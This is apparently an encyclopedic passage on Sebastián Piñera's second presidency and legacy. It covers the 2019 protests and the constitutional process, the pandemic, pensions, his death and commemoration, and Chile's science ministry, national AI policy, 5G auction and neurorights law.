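On 12 November, after a general strike and a night of arson, Piñera chose to seek a political settlement rather than declare a new state of emergency. He called on television for agreements on peace, justice and a new constitution. Party leaders negotiated in Congress for two days and signed an agreement in the early hours of 15 November. El Venezolano (2019) listed the signatories as Piñera's coalition, four centre-left parties and three parties from the Broad Front. Gabriel Boric, a deputy and former student leader, signed in his own name against his party's wishes. The Communist Party stayed out.

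The agreement provided for a referendum in April 2020 on whether to replace the 1980 constitution, which dated from the dictatorship, and on who should write a new one. The drafters would need a two-thirds majority for each article, and voters would decide on the finished text in another referendum. The right gave up a constitution it had long defended, but the two-thirds rule would let it block articles if it won a third of the seats.

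The pandemic delayed the referendum on a new constitution to 25 October 2020, when 78% voted in favour and 79% chose a fully elected convention to write it. Piñera's coalition then won only 37 of the convention's 155 seats. The resulting draft would have declared Chile a plurinational state and abolished the Senate in its current form, and 62% of voters rejected it on 4 September 2022. A second body, in which Kast's Republican Party was the largest group, wrote a much more conservative text. Voters rejected that too, by 56% to 44%, on 17 December 2023. Chile therefore kept the constitution that the agreement was meant to replace, with the many amendments made since 1989.

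### The impeachment attempt and Piñera's responsibility

Opposition deputies brought a constitutional accusation against Piñera in November 2019, the first against a Chilean president in 63 years. It charged him with allowing the security forces to commit systematic human rights violations and with compromising the nation's honour, according to Directorio Legislativo's *Deputies Passes Motion to Reject Constitutional Accusation Against Piñera* (2019). On 11 December the Senate convicted his former interior minister, Andrés Chadwick, by 23 votes to 18 in a separate case over the protests, and barred him from public office for five years.

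The accusation against Piñera himself failed the next day. His defence argued that it did not meet the constitutional requirements, and the Chamber agreed by 79 votes to 73. El Mercurio de Valparaíso's *Cámara de Diputados rechaza la acusación constitucional contra Piñera* (2019) reported that several centrist opposition deputies, including four Christian Democrats, voted with the government. Under the rules, the accusation then counted as never formally submitted, so the Chamber did not rule on whether he was responsible. The impeachment over Dominga two years later did reach the Senate.

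Piñera's defenders credit him with keeping the crisis within democratic institutions. He did not send the army back onto the streets that November, he accepted a process that could have replaced the constitution his own side preferred, and he handed over power on schedule. He had almost no public support, with a December 2019 poll by the think tank CEP putting his approval at 6%. The parties negotiated the agreement themselves, but they could hardly have carried it out if he had opposed it.

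His critics answer that he helped worsen the crisis and then failed to restrain the police. He spoke of war while soldiers were enforcing a curfew. He also kept General Mario Rozas as head of the Carabineros until November 2020, although he had removed Rozas's predecessor in December 2018 after officers killed Camilo Catrillanca, a young Mapuche man, and lied about it. In 2021 the Spanish jurist Baltasar Garzón and Chilean human rights groups asked the International Criminal Court to investigate Piñera for crimes against humanity, but he never stood trial.

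The eye injuries are the strongest part of the case against Piñera. The UN report's conclusions do not show that he ordered abuses, and the killings by soldiers happened within days of a chaotic deployment. But the Medical Association reported 29 severe eye injuries on 22 October, and eye surgeons called for the police to stop using the weapons on 28 October. The police did not suspend the shotguns until 19 November, and then only with an exception for mortal danger. After these warnings, Piñera had about three weeks to insist on a suspension. It is fair to credit him with the political settlement and still hold him politically responsible for that delay.

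Piñera later became less conciliatory. In his 2020 message to Congress, he distinguished "legitimate social demands" from the wave of vandalism (Presidencia de Chile, 2020). In 2023, after leaving office, he described the protests as an unconventional coup d'état.

### The pandemic

Chile recorded its first case of Covid-19 on 3 March 2020, and the street protests soon subsided. The government closed districts one at a time, which it called "dynamic quarantine", and did not lock down all of Santiago until mid-May. By 17 May the disease had killed 450 people, according to a televised address by Piñera (*Cadena Nacional*, 2020). June was far worse. The health minister, Jaime Mañalich, had admitted that he did not know how poor and crowded parts of the capital were. He resigned that month after journalists found that his ministry was reporting many more deaths to the World Health Organization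 than to the Chilean public.

Buying vaccines was the government's clearest success. It negotiated with several manufacturers at once in 2020, before anyone knew which vaccines would work, and the new Ministry of Science helped arrange clinical trials in Chile. The trials helped secure early supplies, especially of CoronaVac from the Chinese company Sinovac, which agreed to supply up to 60 million doses over three years. Mass vaccination began in February 2021 through the public clinics that already gave flu shots. Chile was soon vaccinating faster than almost any other country, and about nine in ten Chileans had completed the initial course by the time Piñera left office.

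Vaccination did not prevent a severe second wave. Intensive care wards filled in March and April 2021, after the government had allowed summer holiday travel and while many people had received only one dose. Chilean researchers studying the records of 10.2 million people estimated that two doses of CoronaVac were 66% effective against Covid-19 and 86% effective against death from it. By March 2022 the country had recorded more than 40,000 confirmed deaths, or well over 50,000 including the health ministry's count of probable cases. That is a high toll for a population of about 19 million, so Chile did much better at vaccinating people than at controlling the virus.

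The government was also slow to provide financial aid. Its first emergency family income, introduced in May 2020, paid poorer households 65,000 pesos (about US$80) a person, with smaller payments in later months. The opposition called it far too small, and Piñera repeatedly enlarged it. From June 2021 a near-universal version paid a family of four 500,000 pesos a month, and it eventually reached about 16 million people. The official poverty rate rose from 8.6% in 2017 to 10.8% in 2020, then fell to 6.5% in 2022.

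By then Congress had turned to pension savings as another source of cash. Chileans save for retirement in individual accounts with private fund managers, a system that Piñera's brother José had designed under Pinochet. In July 2020 Congress passed a bill letting people withdraw 10% of their savings. Members of Piñera's own coalition voted for it despite his warnings that it would ruin future pensions, and he signed it. In December he got Congress to pass his own bill for a second withdrawal instead of the opposition's. He challenged a third in the Constitutional Court in April 2021, but signed it after the court refused to hear the case.

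The three pension withdrawals took out about US$50 billion, roughly a quarter of the funds, and left millions of people with empty accounts. Together with government transfers, they fed a spending boom. The economy shrank by about 6% in 2020 and grew by more than 11% in 2021, and inflation reached 14% in August 2022. Piñera was probably right about the long-term cost, but he had opposed the withdrawals when his government's aid was still small and families needed money at once.

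### Marriage and pensions

On 1 June 2021, in his last annual address to Congress, Piñera announced he would give priority to a same-sex marriage bill that Bachelet had introduced in 2017. This surprised his allies, many of whom opposed the bill, because he had previously said marriage was between a man and a woman. Congress passed it on 7 December, by 21 votes to 8 in the Senate and 82 to 20 in the Chamber. He signed it two days later. The law, which also gave same-sex couples full adoption rights, took effect on 10 March 2022, the day before he left office.

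The guaranteed universal pension became law in January 2022. It paid up to 185,000 pesos a month, about US$230, to people aged 65 and over, except the richest tenth. The basic state pension it replaced had gone only to the poorest 60%. Congress covered part of the cost by cutting tax exemptions, including one on gains from shares. The new pension did not change the private accounts, and it came more than two years after protesters put pensions at the top of their demands. But Boric's government kept it and later raised it.

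Boric beat Kast in the presidential run-off of December 2021. The candidate of Piñera's coalition had finished fourth in the first round.

### The helicopter crash and the state funeral

On 6 February 2024 Piñera flew his Robinson R44 helicopter across Lake Ranco to have lunch with friends. On the return flight, the helicopter crashed into the lake in heavy rain, about 40 metres from the shore. His sister Magdalena and two other passengers swam to safety, but Piñera, aged 74, drowned. The civil aviation authority concluded that he had lost sight of his surroundings in poor visibility, become disoriented and unintentionally descended into the water.

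Boric declared three days of national mourning and gave Piñera a state funeral on 9 February. Some of the miners rescued in 2010 attended. During the 2021 campaign, Boric had warned Piñera that he would face prosecution for human rights violations. At the funeral, Boric called him "a democrat from the very beginning" and acknowledged that the opposition's accusations had at times gone beyond what was fair and reasonable. Members of the Communist Party, part of Boric's governing coalition, criticised the tribute.

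### Commemoration and criticism

Congress approved the main public memorial to Piñera, a monument in Plaza de la Ciudadanía, beside the presidential palace. Kast, by then president, signed the law authorising it, which was published on 30 May 2026 (Diario Oficial, *Ley núm. 21.820*, 2026). The law's five sponsors included a Socialist, José Miguel Insulza, so support reached beyond the right. Private donations and public collections will pay for the work. The Piñera family's foundation will have considerable influence over the project, because its representative chairs the nine-member commission in charge and its board chooses two other members.

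His family began the other tributes. In September 2026 the foundation gave the Catholic University the first part of his archive, 760 documents, objects and books in six boxes (Cooperativa, *Familia de Sebastián Piñera entregó a la UC primera parte*, 2026). *Fundación Presidente Sebastián Piñera concreta primera entrega del archivo presidencial* (Aranda, 2026) described it as the start of a donation in stages. Much more is to come, judging by the five storerooms in the title of Diario Financiero's *Cinco bodegas llenas de material y contando* (2026). In November the university opened a building intended to carry on his legacy (BioBioChile, *De La Moneda a las aulas*, 2026). The family is also promoting a museum of former presidents, with support from people close to Boric and to four earlier centre-left presidents (Palacios, *Museo de los expresidentes*, 2026).

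His daughter Magdalena, a historian who runs the foundation, edited *Sebastián Piñera en 50 voces globales*, a book of testimonies from leaders including Barack Obama and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. She presented it as a tribute to his international leadership (Rosen, 2026, *Sebastián Piñera en 50 voces globales*). The foreign minister attended the book's launch on 12 August 2026. In an interview, Magdalena claimed "cross-party and international agreement" on her father's defence of democracy and human rights, and said that he never saw anyone as an enemy (Browne, 2026, *Magdalena Piñera*).

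The praise from left-wing leaders abroad is evidence of how his peers regarded him, but it appeared in a tribute edited by his daughter. There is no such agreement on human rights. Amnesty International's *Human Rights in the Americas* (2020) called 2019 Chile's worst human rights crisis since Pinochet's regime. The claim that he saw no enemies is also hard to reconcile with the speech of 20 October. *Discurso político en tiempos de crisis* (Gartenlaub and Arenas, 2023) analysed the speeches of his second term and found confrontation among their central themes, alongside efficiency, family, the middle class, the homeland and God.

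## Science, digital technology and artificial intelligence

Piñera's first government tried to widen Chile's economy beyond copper by giving incentives to new companies and to firms that did research. His second government wrote the country's first policy on artificial intelligence (AI) through the science ministry that Bachelet had designed.

### Start-Up Chile and the research tax credit

In 2010 the state development agency, Corfo, launched Start-Up Chile, a programme that paid foreign entrepreneurs to bring young companies to the country. Nicolás Shea, a businessman who advised the economy ministry, had proposed it. Each chosen company received about US$40,000, and its founders received a one-year visa. Corfo took no shares, but the founders had to spend six months in Chile and give talks or advice to local entrepreneurs. A pilot brought in 22 companies, and the government aimed for 1,000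 by 2014.

Critics of Start-Up Chile objected that many founders took the money and left when their six months were up. Supporters replied that the programme was meant to give Chileans contacts abroad and encourage them to start companies, and Corfo later added larger grants for businesses that stayed. The economists Juanita González-Uribe and Michael Leatherbee compared applicants just above and just below the cut-off for selection to test whether the programme helped the companies. The cash grant, which had made the programme famous, and shared office space had no measurable effect. A smaller group that also received training and mentoring went on to raise more money and grow larger, so the training probably helped more than the grant.

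The tax credit for research, introduced in 2008 under Bachelet, let companies subtract 35% of their research spending from their tax bill, but only if they contracted the work to a registered research centre. A reform under Piñera in 2012 extended the credit to research that companies did themselves and tripled the annual limit. By January 2017 the private sector still financed only 31% of Chile's research, against an average of 50% in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, according to the *Discurso de S.E. la Presidenta de la República, Michelle Bachelet Jeria* (2017).

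### The Ministry of Science

Bachelet gave that speech on 16 January 2017, when she signed the bill to create the Ministry of Science. Several ministries ran their own research funds, and a single council, Conicyt, both guided science policy and awarded grants. The bill split those two jobs between the ministry and a new research agency. It also provided for regional offices, a committee of ministers and a permanent advisory council to draw up long-term strategy.

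The bill to create a science ministry was still in Congress when Bachelet left office and Piñera began his second term in March 2018. The official gazette published it as Law 21.105 that August, and in December Piñera appointed Andrés Couve, a neurobiologist, as the first minister. In his annual address to Congress the following June, *Cuenta Pública 2019* (Piñera, 2019), he said "we" had set the new ministry in motion and did not mention his predecessor's role. Bachelet deserves the credit for the design, but Piñera's government turned it into a working institution during the 2019 protests and the pandemic.

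The ministry did not bring a sustained rise in research spending. Bachelet had said that Chile spent 0.38% of GDP on research, against an OECD average of 2.4%. From 2018 to 2021 the figure was about 0.35% each year. Piñera told Congress in 2019 that science and technology would do much to determine which countries succeeded and which failed, but his budgets did not reflect this.

### How the government wrote its AI policy

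In the first half of 2019 the Ministry of Science and two other ministries compared the AI strategies that foreign governments had published. They also found more than 30 AI projects planned or running in Chilean public services. The Ministry of Science took these findings to Piñera, who asked it for a national policy and an action plan, according to the decree that approved the policy, *Aprueba Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (Ministerio de Ciencia, 2021).

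The Senate had reached the same conclusion separately. In September 2019 its committee on future challenges produced the report *Inteligencia artificial para Chile* (Senado de Chile, 2019), whose subtitle stressed the urgency of a strategy. Guido Girardi, a centre-left senator, led the committee, and its other members were a Christian Democrat, a Socialist and one senator from each of the two main parties of the right.

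The committee's expert advisers presented their findings to Piñera on 12 September. Ten days later, El Mercurio reported that he had joked that he would put US$800 million into AI if Congress passed his tax reform. For comparison, the state's entire research budget in early 2017 was about 650 billion pesos, or roughly US$1 billion.

Three of the scientists told the newspaper that they would hold him to his promise. They praised his enthusiasm but said Chile had too few specialists and invested too little. "If we want to do something, we have to put in the resources too," said Néstor Becerra, an engineering professor at the University of Chile. José Rodríguez, a winner of the national prize for applied science, contrasted Chile's investment with the €1.5 billion France was putting into AI. The group suggested paying for university chairs in the subject.

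That month the ministry also appointed 12 experts to help draft the policy, and added two academics who had led the writing of the Senate report. The 2019 protests and then the pandemic slowed the work, and most of the public consultation took place in 2020. According to the decree, more than 8,000 people took part. Over 1,300 answered an open call for contributions, 400 attended regional meetings, and others organised 70 discussion groups of their own. But more than 5,300 took part in online seminars, many of them presumably to learn rather than contribute. When the ministry published a draft in December 2020, 209 people and organisations sent detailed comments, which is a respectable response to a technical document and a better measure of how many people helped to shape the text.

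Couve presented the finished policy in October 2021 at the Cerro Calán observatory in Santiago, with senators from Girardi's committee, as Semanario Local reported. The decree, dated 20 September, appeared in the official gazette on 3 December, three months before Piñera left office.

### What the policy contains

The National AI Policy covers the ten years to 2031. It aims to take Chile past the OECD average on several measures of AI and make it the leader in Latin America. At the time, Chile ranked 47th worldwide in an index of governments' readiness for AI, five places behind Uruguay. The policy has three parts, called axes.

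The first axis covers the trained people, computing infrastructure and data that a country needs before it can use AI. By one estimate in the decree, Chile was short of about 65,000 digital professionals a year. It had one researcher for every thousand workers, an eighth of the OECD average. The ministry proposed teaching the basics of AI in schools and technical colleges, and introducing certificates for skills and experience instead of course attendance.

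The second axis covers research and the adoption of AI by companies and the state. It openly acknowledges that public bodies were buying systems without understanding them and then using them badly. The remedies include training for officials, new purchasing rules and a regular census of AI in public services. A chapter on climate change is less reliable. It repeats a forecast that training algorithms would consume half the world's electricity by 2030, but later projections put the share of all data centres at a few percent.

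The third axis covers ethics, law and the effects of AI on society. The ministry's main concerns were biased data, surveillance by facial recognition and other biometric methods, loss of privacy and the automation of jobs. The forecasts it cited for jobs varied widely. The average likelihood of automation in Chile was between 42% and 52%, among the highest in the OECD, according to one forecast. According to another, automation would affect 1% of jobs in the early 2020s and 28% by the end of the 2030s.

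The first of four general principles, which ties AI to human well-being and human rights, covers safety, mostly in the sense of security and fair treatment. Developers should check systems for weaknesses, avoid data that would lead to arbitrary discrimination, and protect critical algorithms whose failure under attack could endanger the country.

The ministry planned an "agile" public body that would set requirements for responsible AI while avoiding over-regulation. The body would issue guides to good practice and might let companies test some products under relaxed rules. For algorithms that make decisions about citizens, the ministry promised standards and recommendations on transparency. It argued that legislation was too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. The policy therefore had little force outside government, since companies would face no penalty for ignoring a recommendation.

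The ministry also wanted Chile to have a say in international rules. It cited a review of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, none of which came from Latin America or Africa.

### Funding, the 2024 update and the AI bill

The scientists' complaint about money was largely justified. In the decree, the government promised to direct resources towards AI research but named no sum in that passage, and it left the detailed measures, deadlines and responsible bodies to a separate action plan. The clearest new investment was the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA), which brought together several universities and won long-term funding from the state research agency in 2021. It gave Chilean researchers some of the critical mass that Rodríguez had said they lacked, though its grant was a small fraction of the US$800 million in Piñera's joke.

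Chile has since ranked first in the Latin American AI Index, which may suggest that the policy's regional goal was within reach. The index is not wholly independent, though, because Chile's CENIA compiles it with the UN's economic commission for the region.

Boric's government kept the policy and updated it in 2024. Aisén Etcheverry, who had attended the 2021 launch as head of the research agency, was by then science minister. The update mainly rewrote the third axis, reorganising it around governance and ethics. It drew on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and UNESCO's assessment of Chile. The science ministry lists later projects that went well beyond the original text, including a national plan for data centres, supercomputing for AI and a Latin American language model. A regional science official, Castro Gallastegui, also pointed to a doctorate in AI in the Biobío region,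 which she called the first in Spanish-speaking America.

The larger change was a turn to binding law. In May 2024 Boric sent Congress a bill that follows the European Union in regulating AI according to risk. It would ban some uses, such as systems that manipulate people without their knowledge, and place duties on suppliers and operators of high-risk systems. The Chamber of Deputies passed it in October 2025 and sent it to the Senate. Piñera's ministry had preferred guidance that it could revise quickly. The bill's supporters think guidance is not enough where a system can damage someone's rights, while its critics fear European-style duties will burden a small industry.

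### Piñera on technology and the 5G speech

A ministry and its advisers wrote the policy and its decree, which give little idea of what Piñera himself thought about AI. In *La nueva revolución tecnológica* (Piñera, 2015), a column published before his second term, he predicted that robots able "to think and decide" would replace manual work and some intellectual work. He expected mines without miners and transport without drivers. He argued that Chile was falling behind and that the tax, labour and education reforms of Bachelet, then president, were outdated. He wanted more flexible employment law, training in digital skills for workers and a permanent institution to oversee digital policy.

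Piñera's best-known remarks on technology concern 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. On 31 July 2020 he announced that Chile would auction 5G radio frequencies in four parallel tenders, according to Convergencia Latina's *Chilean government launches 5G tender and plans investments of US$3 billion* (2020). On 17 August he promoted the plan in a speech to university rectors and telecommunications companies.

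The written text, *5G* (Piñera, 2020), opens with technological change in general. Piñera asks whether Chile's laws are ready for AI, robotics and virtual reality. He then recalls the 2019 G7 summit at Biarritz, which he attended as a guest, and says that leaders there discussed "a new threat" from machines that could read people's thoughts and even plant thoughts and feelings in their minds. He concludes that the future is full of both opportunities and threats. He turns to 5G only after a passage on modernising the state, and later calls it the nervous system of a digital society.

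In a video passage transcribed in Alba Alvarado's master's paper in law, *Neuroderechos* (2022), Piñera ran these ideas together. He called 5G "a cosmic leap" that would change people's lives more than all earlier technologies had. He went straight on to the possibility that machines could read thoughts and insert feelings into human brains, and then described 5G as a nervous system. He did not mention the summit or use the word "threat", and what he had written as a warning about another technology now sounded like a promise about 5G.

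Conspiracy theories about 5G were already circulating during the pandemic, and believers took the clip as an admission. 5G cannot do what they feared. It carries data by radio between devices, while reading brain activity requires sensors on the head or electrodes inside it, and software to interpret the signals. A mobile network could carry the resulting data but could not collect them from a passer-by. The written text makes it fairly clear that Piñera knew the difference and expressed himself badly.

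In neither the 2015 column nor the written 5G speech did Piñera discuss humans losing control of AI or AI causing a catastrophe.

### The 5G auction

Piñera also said in the speech that 5G would make browsing ten times faster and bring nearly US$3 billion of investment over five years. Companies would have to roughly double Chile's 30,000 antennas. Bidders had to commit to covering at least 90% of the population, as well as hospitals, ports and other public sites. The government would judge bids first on technical quality and coverage, and on price only if it still had to choose between bids.

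The auction ended in February 2021 and raised about US$453 million. Entel, Movistar and WOM won the main 5G band. Chile was the first country in Latin America to hold a large 5G auction, as Piñera had promised. Services started that December, but WOM fell behind on its commitments and filed for bankruptcy protection in 2024.

Piñera also presented 5G as a remedy for inequality. At the start of the roll-out he said that wide coverage would help to "close the digital divide", El Maule Informa reported. But two days after the August 2020 speech, his telecommunications undersecretary, Pamela Gidi, had told a Senate committee that better fibre-optic coverage should close the divide, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Chile Government Officials* (2020). Only 54% of homes had fixed broadband, and only a quarter of those connections used fibre. Companies had not laid cables in some areas where people could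 pay for them, and people in other areas could not afford the service available.

Gidi was probably right, since a faster mobile network does little for a household that cannot afford to use it. The government was also working on fibre. It had finished an undersea and overland cable to the far south in 2019 and was backing a national network from Arica, near the Peruvian border, to Aysén in Patagonia.

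### Neurorights and the Emotiv ruling

A constitutional amendment also dealt with the machines that Piñera had mentioned. In May 2017 the neurobiologist Rafael Yuste gathered scientists at Columbia University in New York to discuss the risks of devices that record or alter brain activity. They called for new human rights, later known as neurorights. Alba Alvarado sets out Yuste's list: mental privacy, personal identity and free decision-making, fair access to technology that enhances the mind, and protection from bias. The ethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno had proposed a different list that included "cognitive liberty", roughly the freedom to control one's own mind.

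Girardi and his committee supported Yuste. In October 2020 the five senators behind the AI report introduced both the amendment and a separate, more detailed bill on neurorights. The amendment added to the constitution's existing guarantee of physical and mental integrity, stating that scientific and technological development must serve people. It also required the law to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it, but did not include either list of rights. Some Chilean legal scholars thought the amendment unnecessary because the constitution already protected privacy and integrity. Supporters answered that Chile should set limits before the devices became common. Congress approved the change with support from all sides.

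Piñera promulgated the amendment as Law 21.383 in October 2021, the month his government launched the AI policy. He gave his speech about thought-reading machines two months before the senators introduced their text, but they were already working with Yuste, and the initiative was theirs. The more detailed bill had not passed when Piñera left office.

Girardi himself brought the first important test case after leaving the Senate. He had bought Insight, a headset that measures electrical activity in the brain through sensors on the scalp, from the American company Emotiv. The company stored his recordings on its servers, and he could not export them without a paid licence. Girardi sued, arguing that Emotiv had put the privacy of his brain data at risk. Emotiv replied that users agreed to its terms and that it removed identifying details before using data for research.

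An appeals court in Santiago rejected the case, but on 9 August 2023 the Supreme Court ruled for Girardi. It held that Emotiv needed his express consent to use his data for research, even in anonymous form, and ordered the company to delete everything it held on him. It also told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. Lawyers have called the judgment the first in the world to protect neurorights. The court cited the 2021 amendment but also relied on the right to privacy and older rules about research on human beings, so Girardi might have won without the amendment.
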